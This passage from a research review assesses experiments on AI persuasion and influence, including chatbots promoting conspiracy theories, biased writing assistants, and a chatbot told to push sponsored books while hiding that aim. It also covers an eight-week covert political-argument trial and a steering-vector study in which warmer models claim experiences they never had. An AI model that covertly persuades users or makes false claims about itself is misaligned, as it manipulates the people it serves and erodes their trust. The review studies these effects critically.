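In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted a post as shared if the rating was above 50. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in favour by almost nine points, but neither increase was quite statistically significant,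 and Gemini had no detectable effect.

Refusals by GPT-5.2 explain only part of this difference. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking still shifted posts about three times as much as promotion. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Participants may also have wanted to appear sensible in a post that was only imagined and had no consequences for them. The researchers argue against a general wish to please them as the explanation, since promotion did raise private belief, but this doesn't rule out a wish to look respectable. If the difference also holds for real posts, false beliefs gained from a chatbot would spread less easily than corrections. People could still act on those beliefs privately, for example when deciding about a vaccine.

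### Accurate history with a slant

An accurate answer can be slanted even if nobody intends it to be. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by GPT-4o with summaries from Wikipedia. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read GPT-4o's default version, for which the model was told to act as a historian and teacher. Others read a version with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate.

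Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 (0.14 SD) |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 (0.28 SD) |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 (0.13 SD) |

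These shifts are small, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale for the default summaries and about five for the liberal ones. The paper describes the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but it looks like a change of category only because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5.

The result for the default summaries is also the least certain. When Shu and colleagues divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default version had no detectable effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect. The liberal framing moved all three groups by a similar amount, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

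The comparison with Wikipedia also doesn't show which text is neutral. If Wikipedia's summaries leaned slightly conservative on these events, a balanced summary would also produce a liberal shift by comparison. Still, a user who asks for a summary of a strike wants information and has little reason to look for a slant. A model may also use the same framing in answers to millions of similar questions. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to use liberal framing by default for a wide range of similar events, although they tested the effect on readers for only two. Other models may lean differently or not at all.

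### Writing with a slanted assistant

Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions could influence the writer. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to argue that it is, some had one set up to argue that it isn't, and the rest wrote without AI. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to hold the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

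Slanted suggestions would unsurprisingly produce slanted text, since accepting them is quicker than typing. The change in opinion is more interesting, but the arguments in the suggestions could explain it, and people might have found those arguments just as convincing in a leaflet.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In one of them, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with unaided writing, according to *AI autocomplete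 suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). This is roughly 12 points out of 100, in the same range as the effect of chatbots that argue openly, although the topics and scales differ. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

Something about writing must therefore add to the effect. Suppose someone begins a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant completes it with an argument for abolition. If she accepts the suggestion, she has stated this view as her own. She may feel uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't believe (cognitive dissonance) and change her belief to match. Or she may have had no firm view and infer one from what she wrote, as self-perception theory predicts. The suggestion may also draw her attention to arguments on one side, which then come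 to mind more easily when she answers the survey (biased scanning).

The experiments cannot separate these explanations, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan, but one result favours biased scanning, at least slightly. About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions still shifted. They had not put the AI's words into their essays, so they had less to justify afterwards. However, they might have paraphrased the suggestions, and because they chose to accept none, they may have differed from the control group from the start. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, cites earlier research on a related effect, that assistants can lead writers to take mental shortcuts that undermine what people normally learn from writing.

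The other experiment was better designed to measure change, because the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Opinions again moved in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's did not change. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no detectable difference.

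### Sponsored books

A shopping assistant is perhaps the most obvious place for a company to use hidden influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive the one they chose. They used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the books participants saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

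One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Three others had instructions to persuade people to choose those books. Of these three, one also warned participants about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", while another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Shopping tool | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
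| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

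Replacing search with a chatbot did not by itself clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the results were similar for all five models. Even the chatbot that concealed its purpose raised the share by 18 percentage points compared with search.

The size of the effect partly reflects the low stakes. The chatbot's search tool returned five books that matched the request, and the researchers chose the sponsored one at random, so it was as likely as the others to suit the reader. A reader with no strong preference among them loses little by following a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might differ for electronics or financial products, where a poor choice costs much more. They also note that a real advertiser could match products to customers, which might make persuasion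 more effective.

The chatbots could usually persuade people without lying. When told to persuade, they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly. Playing down the alternatives in these ways predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not randomise the techniques. In political persuasion, by contrast, information density was the best predictor. Playing down the alternatives is also harder to police, because a regulator could check every statement about a sponsored book and find them all true.

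The label was associated with 5.7 percentage points fewer sponsored choices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors in the paper imply an interval from roughly −12.5 to 1, so the label may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to establish. The comparison is also less reliable because Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, with separately recruited participants.

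To find out whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the five conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the others. The result does suggest that participants were not noticeably worse off, but it might be different if a chatbot were selling an inferior product.

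After learning which books were sponsored, participants could decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up, which is a substantial reaction to learning about an influence that had probably left them no worse off.

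### Influence that people do not notice

People mostly failed to identify sponsored books because they didn't suspect bias. Only 22% of those who used the unlabelled persuading chatbot reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books it had favoured. Users of the writing assistants were similarly unsuspecting, and roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

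People can also fail to notice that their own opinion has changed, which is different from failing to notice a slant. Most users of the writing assistants denied that the assistants had influenced their thinking. This can't have been true on average, though some may well have been right about themselves. Those whose opinions did change cannot know what they would have thought without the assistant.

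Knowing about the slant does not reliably protect people either. Labels had little effect on book buyers, and warnings had no detectable effect on writers. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a chatbot became less persuasive after users read that it might be biased. Some read that it had learned from sources favouring the opposing party, which gave them a reason to distrust it. A shopper learns much less from a "Sponsored" label about how the chatbot will treat the alternatives.

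All of these experiments measured people during or soon after a single session. With repeated use, a slanted assistant could shift its users' views further each time, or users could learn to recognise the slant and discount it. Costello and colleagues found some support for both possibilities. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people with more trust in AI were easier to persuade. But the study did not randomly assign AI use or trust, and frequent users may have been more sceptical from the start.

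A longer experiment with deliberately false claims would also be hard to justify. Researchers who persuade someone of a conspiracy theory have to correct it before that person leaves, so they can't find out whether the belief would have lasted a month.

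## Political influence in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment, which is a randomised experiment that takes place during people's ordinary use of a product. The chatbot could argue its case for two months because the topic was an ordinary policy, whereas researchers can't leave people believing a conspiracy theory for that long. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, also worked on the advertising scenario of Chen and colleagues.

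The argument about attention doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot people already open every day, and the experiment is relevant to that case. If getting people's attention were the only obstacle, such a company could change its users' political views quite easily.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the participant's initial view without revealing its purpose. A control group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

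Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, as in the earlier worked example, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

Nine points is close to the average effect in the *Science* study, so these participants were about as easy to persuade as those in other experiments. The small covert effect therefore can't be due to unusually stubborn participants or to a policy on which nobody changes their mind.

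The size of the covert effect is less certain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could shift the unadjusted difference between two groups' averages by almost 0.09 SD in either direction. Adjusting for people's starting attitudes would reduce this margin. The true effect could still be zero, or perhaps three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36 SD.

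The control group also used a chatbot, so the experiment measures the added effect of the covert instructions. Any slant in the unmodified chatbot would have influenced both groups, so comparing them would reveal little of its effect. To measure the political influence of chatbots as companies normally release them, researchers would need a comparison group that used no chatbot or a different one.

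Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing as a claim about the effect on each user. But the risk also depends on the number of users. Suppose that all six of the leading chatbots, with their 121 million daily users, covertly argued for the same policy, and that half of those users opposed it:

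121,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 605,000 people

This is about ten times the 57,000 in the advertising scenario. The case is extreme because rival companies would have to cooperate and keep the instructions secret. The true effect could also be zero. However, the scenario would require no advertising.

### Weak arguments, or few of them?

A small average effect could mean that the covert arguments were weak, or that people rarely encountered them. The amount of influencing content that a person actually receives is called the dose. In a field experiment, researchers control which chatbot people use, but the dose depends on what those people choose to talk about. In the simplest case:

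average effect = share who encounter the arguments × effect on those who do

Here is an invented example with two chatbots, each with 1,000 users:

| Chatbot | Users who encounter its arguments | Effect on each of them (points) | Average effect on all users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, rare topic | 100 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Weak arguments, common topic | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both average effects equal 0.034 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points. But if an election made everyone ask about the policy, the average effect of the chatbot with strong arguments could rise to 8.5 points, while the other chatbot's would stay about the same.

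Kalla's two effects allow a rough estimate of how rarely the topic came up, assuming a covert encounter was as persuasive as the open conversation. If the effect did not fade, one encounter each for about 9% of participants (0.034 ÷ 0.36) would account for the average covert effect. In the experiments described earlier, roughly 40% of an effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, and the typical encounter came a month before the final survey, about 24% of participants would have needed one encounter to produce the same average. If the policy came up several times for most participants, the arguments must have been weak.

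A chatbot that hides its purpose will probably make weaker arguments than one that persuades openly. Open persuasion works largely by supplying many facts, but someone who wants help with a tax form won't read 30 claims about tax policy. A covert chatbot also has to fit its case into an answer to some other question, or the user may notice.

People are usually harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found this in Britain. In the United States, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings in two studies with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216 people. The warnings reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46% (interval 33% to 58%) in an analysis that excluded one warning because participants may have dropped out unevenly. But when Chen and colleagues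 had a chatbot claim to be human, it made no detectable difference. Knowing about the attempt to persuade seems to matter more than knowing that the chatbot is an AI.

The experiments with writing assistants and book recommendations suggest that the rarity of conversations about the policy was at least part of the explanation. Covert influence had large effects within a single session in those experiments, but the researchers had given everyone a task on the relevant subject, whereas Kalla's participants decided for themselves whether to mention the policy. Most people probably have little reason to discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot in any given week, so rarity seems more likely to be the main cause, although weak arguments could have contributed a good deal.

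It would be fairer to compare participants who raised the policy with the covert chatbot and participants who raised it with the unmodified one. Those who never raised it would be a poor comparison group, because people who like to discuss economics differ from those who don't. But if only 10% raised the policy, each group would have about 105 people, too few to measure a moderate effect with any precision.

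### Attention

Simon points out that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. He says these obstacles also limit the good that persuasive AI could do, such as helping people quit smoking.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) claims that AI's success at persuading people in experiments does not translate to the real world. Participants have volunteered to pay attention to long conversations full of information, and he thinks their willingness suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. In experiments, the AI can also write several coherent paragraphs at a time to a reader who trusts it by default, whereas a canvasser has little time to get someone's attention.

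There is good evidence for the point about attention, but less for the one about weak beliefs. In Kalla's experiment, an open conversation shifted opinion by 21 percentage points against people's previous view, and in the contests with human persuaders, the AI won over almost half of those who initially disagreed. Many people probably have only loose opinions on a particular economic policy, whether or not they are in an experiment. The smaller effects on support for Trump and Harris suggest that familiarity with the subject matters more than willingness to join a study.

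Participants in the field experiment used the chatbot for eight weeks, but they gave it their attention only for whatever they had come to ask. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but it still needs users who want to talk about politics. It could instruct the chatbot to raise the subject, which would expose users to more political content but probably also lead more of them to notice the attempt to influence them or leave.

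Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot produced no large effect of this kind. But the chatbot was new to its users, so the result may not apply to people who have used the same commercial product for years.

### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues also turned the problem of attention into a price. They divided the cost of one contact by the increase in support that it should leave about a month later. For a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, campaign practitioners estimated a cost of $50 per 1,000 views, or $0.05 each. In the survey experiment, a filmed appeal had left support about 5 percentage points higher, but Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of this effect would survive in the real world:

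$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter

They assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. An advertisement on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations for $199.74. With another $0.05 for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48. The journal version of the paper, which Simon cites, gives a range of $48 to $75.

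This makes the chatbot look cheaper, but only because of the 1% assumption. It was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, and the median was 14%. Using the median for the advertisement gives a very different result:

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded voter

The practitioners' price was also high. Google's data suggest a price of between $2.70 and $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would reduce the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect remained. Chen and colleagues call their choices conservative, meaning they did not want to overstate the effect of traditional campaigning, but the same choices favour the chatbot in the comparison.

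Treating the two differently is somewhat justified, because an advertisement counts as viewed even if the viewer has left the room, whereas everyone counted as having a conversation has typed at least one message. A chatbot might therefore lose less of its effect outside a survey than an advertisement does. But even if it lost nothing, $48 is almost seven times the $7 that the median expert's estimate implies for advertising. If it too kept only 14% of its effect, persuading one voter would cost roughly $340 to $530.

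Better models could narrow this gap. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas Chen and colleagues had found no consistent advantage. Doubling the chatbot's effect would halve its cost per voter. Cheaper models would hardly help, because almost all of the $3.68 is spent on getting someone to start talking and only about 1% on running the model.

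The number of people a model can talk to also limits how many voters it can win. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win an estimated 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 voters, even on the pessimistic assumption that only 1% of those reached would talk to the model. Both estimates are based on changed survey answers, not observed votes.

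### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign typically supplies its speeches, press releases and other approved material, and the chatbot draws on these instead of the open web. The chatbot sends each voter a first message, and the voter can reply or opt out. Convos.ai, one company that provides this service, rates each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100 and passes the score to the campaign, which can also see what the voter wrote.

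Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, said it had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2% of messages. The share of voters who replied may be higher if some received several messages. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. These rates are similar to the 0.9% in Chen and colleagues' test with a paid advertisement.

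Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That is far longer than the nine-minute conversations that changed attitudes in the *Science* study, even if a text exchange includes long pauses. Tadepalli nevertheless presents the figure as a sign of how little the technology achieved, and as if it described Parsi's campaign.

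Vector says it trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a technique that did worse in the *Science* study than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing might still be the better choice for texting, where a stranger who receives a dense paragraph of facts can stop replying.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how these conversations affected votes. The firms report how many people replied and how long they stayed. Convos.ai's score estimates how much a voter supports the candidate, but a voter with a high score may have already been a supporter. To estimate the effect, a campaign would have had to leave a random share of voters untexted and compare them with the voters it texted.

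A rough calculation suggests the effect was small. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had raised support by 5 percentage points, the lasting effect found in Chen and colleagues' survey, the firm would have won about 1,750 supporters across all the campaigns it worked for. By the same calculation, Parsi would have won 20. Some conversations were probably meant to find out what voters cared about rather than to persuade them, so the real numbers may be lower.

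The texts may also have lost the campaigns some goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research measures attitude change when people have no choice about exposure, and ignores whether people consider this kind of outreach legitimate. Parsi's campaign told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, which most states do not require, and Parsi says he personally called everyone who expressed concern about the tool.

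The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of that money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. Political strategists said the advertisements were not decisive, partly because many showed absurd scenes, such as Democratic politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse.

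We can learn little about chatbots from these advertisements. They are videos that voters can't interact with, so making them with AI doesn't change how they reach or persuade people.

### What an election result can tell us

Tadepalli infers from the midterms that AI persuasion did not work. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertising, so he would have expected them to outperform the polls if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

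But without random assignment, nobody knows how the Republicans would have done if the advertisements hadn't run. Suppose the advertisements raised a losing candidate's share of the vote from 45% to 46%. Nobody could see that gain from the result alone. Polls don't solve this problem, because they already reflect any minds the advertisements changed before the interviews, and a polling error of four points can easily hide an effect of one.

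Ordinary campaigning rarely has a visible effect either. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Researchers needed random assignment to measure effects that small. If AI advertisements worked as well as conventional ones, the midterms would probably have looked much the same.

The election is better evidence against very large effects. If AI messages had moved most of the people they reached by 20 percentage points, the party that paid for most of the messages would probably not have lost so heavily. It is reasonable to conclude that AI did not overwhelm the election, but not that it had no effect. Kalla's experiment supports Tadepalli's scepticism much better than the midterms do because it had a control group, but it tested everyday chatbot use rather than campaign messages.

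Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for such operations, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. According to CNA, the network analysis firm Graphika found during the midterms that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

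This fits the argument that reaching people is the main difficulty. But the evidence comes only from detected operations, and OpenAI's first report covers models much weaker than today's. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed and might be discovered only much later. Accounts that post clumsy propaganda to one another are relatively easy to find, so the known cases may make such operations look less effective than they are.

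## Experiments on emotions, attachment and flattery

Kalla's covert chatbot could argue for its position only when a user mentioned economic policy, but almost any conversation with a chatbot can leave someone cheerful, irritated or less lonely. People who call AI "emotionally intelligent" tend to mix up three abilities: recognising what a person feels, changing their mood in one session, and creating an attachment over weeks. A program can have one without the others. ELIZA, for example, seemed understanding to many users but could not recognise emotions.

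### Recognising emotions

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor has left, and asks whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask how best to respond to a feeling, for example what a newcomer should do when nobody at work is friendly. The models, which included ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored 81% on average, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

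Those people were students, university staff and online workers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would beat an experienced counsellor. The models may also have seen some of the questions during training, since the full lists for three of the tests are online. But the models scored 86% on another test with copyrighted questions. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and the 467 people who took them found them about as difficult as the originals. Separate raters judged that 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any original. Memorisation therefore probably explains only part of the result.

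These models date from 2024, and their successors are unlikely to do worse on such tests. But a test score can't show influence, because the person in the question is fictional and nobody's feelings change. A real user may describe a situation misleadingly or ignore good advice. The score also doesn't show how a company would use the ability. A chatbot that detects that someone feels abandoned could use this to comfort them or to time an offer of a paid subscription.

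### Warm and cold versions of one model

To test whether a chatbot's warmth creates attachment, researchers have to vary the warmth and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by altering a single model, the freely available Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Comparing a companion app such as Replika with ChatGPT wouldn't isolate the effect of warmth, because the two also differ in their models, design and customers.

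A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another such list, a steering vector, that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking behaviour. The altered model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, confides more over time and shows an interest in the user. The researchers added the vector in different amounts:

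new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is warmest at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. The experiment therefore resembles a drug trial with several doses. System prompt instructions would be harder to adjust this finely and easier for users to override. In a preliminary test with 297 people, the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about as coherent.

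In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about UK policy. Some could talk to a version that remembered their earlier conversations. About 89% completed the study.

The table shows the average difference between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0), in points on 0–100 scales.

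| What participants reported | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
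| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

People found the warm versions of the chatbot more pleasant than the cold ones, but not more useful. A chatbot's manner can therefore affect mood in a single session, though the effect was small, at 2.5 points. The comparison also leaves out the unaltered model. Part of each difference may come from the cold versions putting people off, so a warm chatbot might differ less from an ordinary one than from a cold one.

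Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and were lower at +1, where the model may have seemed overfamiliar. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. To place other models on this scale, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. If the conversion from ratings to λ is right, ordinary chatbots were already close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

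Talking about emotional matters instead of policy also increased reliance, by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of warmth. This gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants noticed it. Even without a memory, the warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones.

### Changing a belief without arguing for it

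In the political experiments, chatbots changed beliefs mostly by supplying claims about the subject. Here, participants discussed their own lives or UK policy, yet became more inclined to think that AI is conscious. After a month of short chats, their beliefs had shifted by almost five points, about half the effect of a conversation with a chatbot that openly argues a political case. Most still believed that AI is not conscious.

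Participants had some apparent evidence, since the warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences. A language model's claim to remember a childhood holiday, for example, is false. If such claims caused the shift, part of it was manipulation in the sense used here, even though nobody intended to change views about consciousness. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of these claims, because the steering vector also changed the jokes and friendly questions.

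Kirk and colleagues conclude that this shift requires repeated conversations. They base this on a second experiment, in which 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions a month later. The warm versions had no detectable effect on these people's belief that AI is conscious. But a single conversation could have had an effect that faded within the month, as most persuasive effects do.

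### Wanting more and liking less

Warmth lost some of its appeal. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only four points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19:

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 7 points

Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the cold chatbot more. The improvement in mood after talking to a warm version also shrank over the month.

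At the same time, some signs of attachment grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points per week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people with an addiction may crave a drug that they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues argue that a milder form of this separation appeared in their experiment.

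This evidence doesn't fully support the comparison with addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People can feel sad at the end of an evening class without craving more lessons. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, which suggests that the relationship wasn't deepening in other ways either.

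Participants' interest in future AI companionship is better evidence. After adjusting for initial interest, it was 5.8 points higher (interval 3.2 to 8.5) among those who had talked to a warm version. This comparison is randomised and doesn't depend on the last week's sadness. However, what people say they want is a poor guide to how much they will use a companion app.

The researchers also gave participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. After a month, 44% did, compared with about 28% after a single conversation, a rate implied by the reported odds ratio of 2.02. Goodbyes were therefore about 1.6 times as common after a month. Kirk and colleagues describe them as twice as likely, but their figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, and some of those who stayed for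 a month may simply have been more polite. The share who said goodbye did not differ clearly between the warm and cold versions.

To look for dependence in individuals, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell over time. For about 23%, liking fell and sadness rose, which the paper calls a sign of dependency formation. This figure isn't alarming in itself, because 25% of people would show this pattern if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall and the two were unrelated.

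The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of roughly four percentage points. When people who talked to a warm version about emotional topics were compared with people who talked to a cold version about politics, the difference was about one in 11, or nine percentage points. Warmth and emotional topics seem to make the pattern somewhat more common, but showing the pattern isn't a diagnosis of dependence.

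### Four weeks of text and voice

Speaking with a chatbot is more like talking to a person than typing is, which might make it easier to become attached. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a four-week experiment with 981 people. The paper's first version lists seven of the researchers at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

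The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also let some participants talk about anything and gave others personal or non-personal topics. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, which roughly means use that a person struggles to control.

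Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, according to the revised abstract of October 2025. The experiment could still have missed small effects, because with about 327 people in each of the three voice and text groups, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.15 SD in either direction, before adjusting for starting scores. A large effect of voice on the average person's loneliness is unlikely.

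Every group in the trial used a chatbot, as in Kalla's experiment, so the trial can't show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier than not using one.

### Heavy users

In this trial, choosing to use the chatbot more was correlated with worse outcomes, whichever version participants had. People who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive also reported more dependence and problematic use.

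The researchers assigned the voice and the topics, but participants decided how much to talk beyond what the study required. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may use the chatbot for hours and feel lonelier by the fourth week, even if the chatbot is a comfort. Long evenings with the chatbot may also replace time with friends and so make people lonelier. Both processes would produce the same correlation between use and loneliness, and they could reinforce each other.

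A seven-day study of companion chatbots in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found a correlation in the opposite direction. Loneliness fell more among participants who sent more messages. This result was exploratory and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the number of words per message made no clear difference. People may write to a chatbot more because it is helping them, so this correlation doesn't establish causation either.

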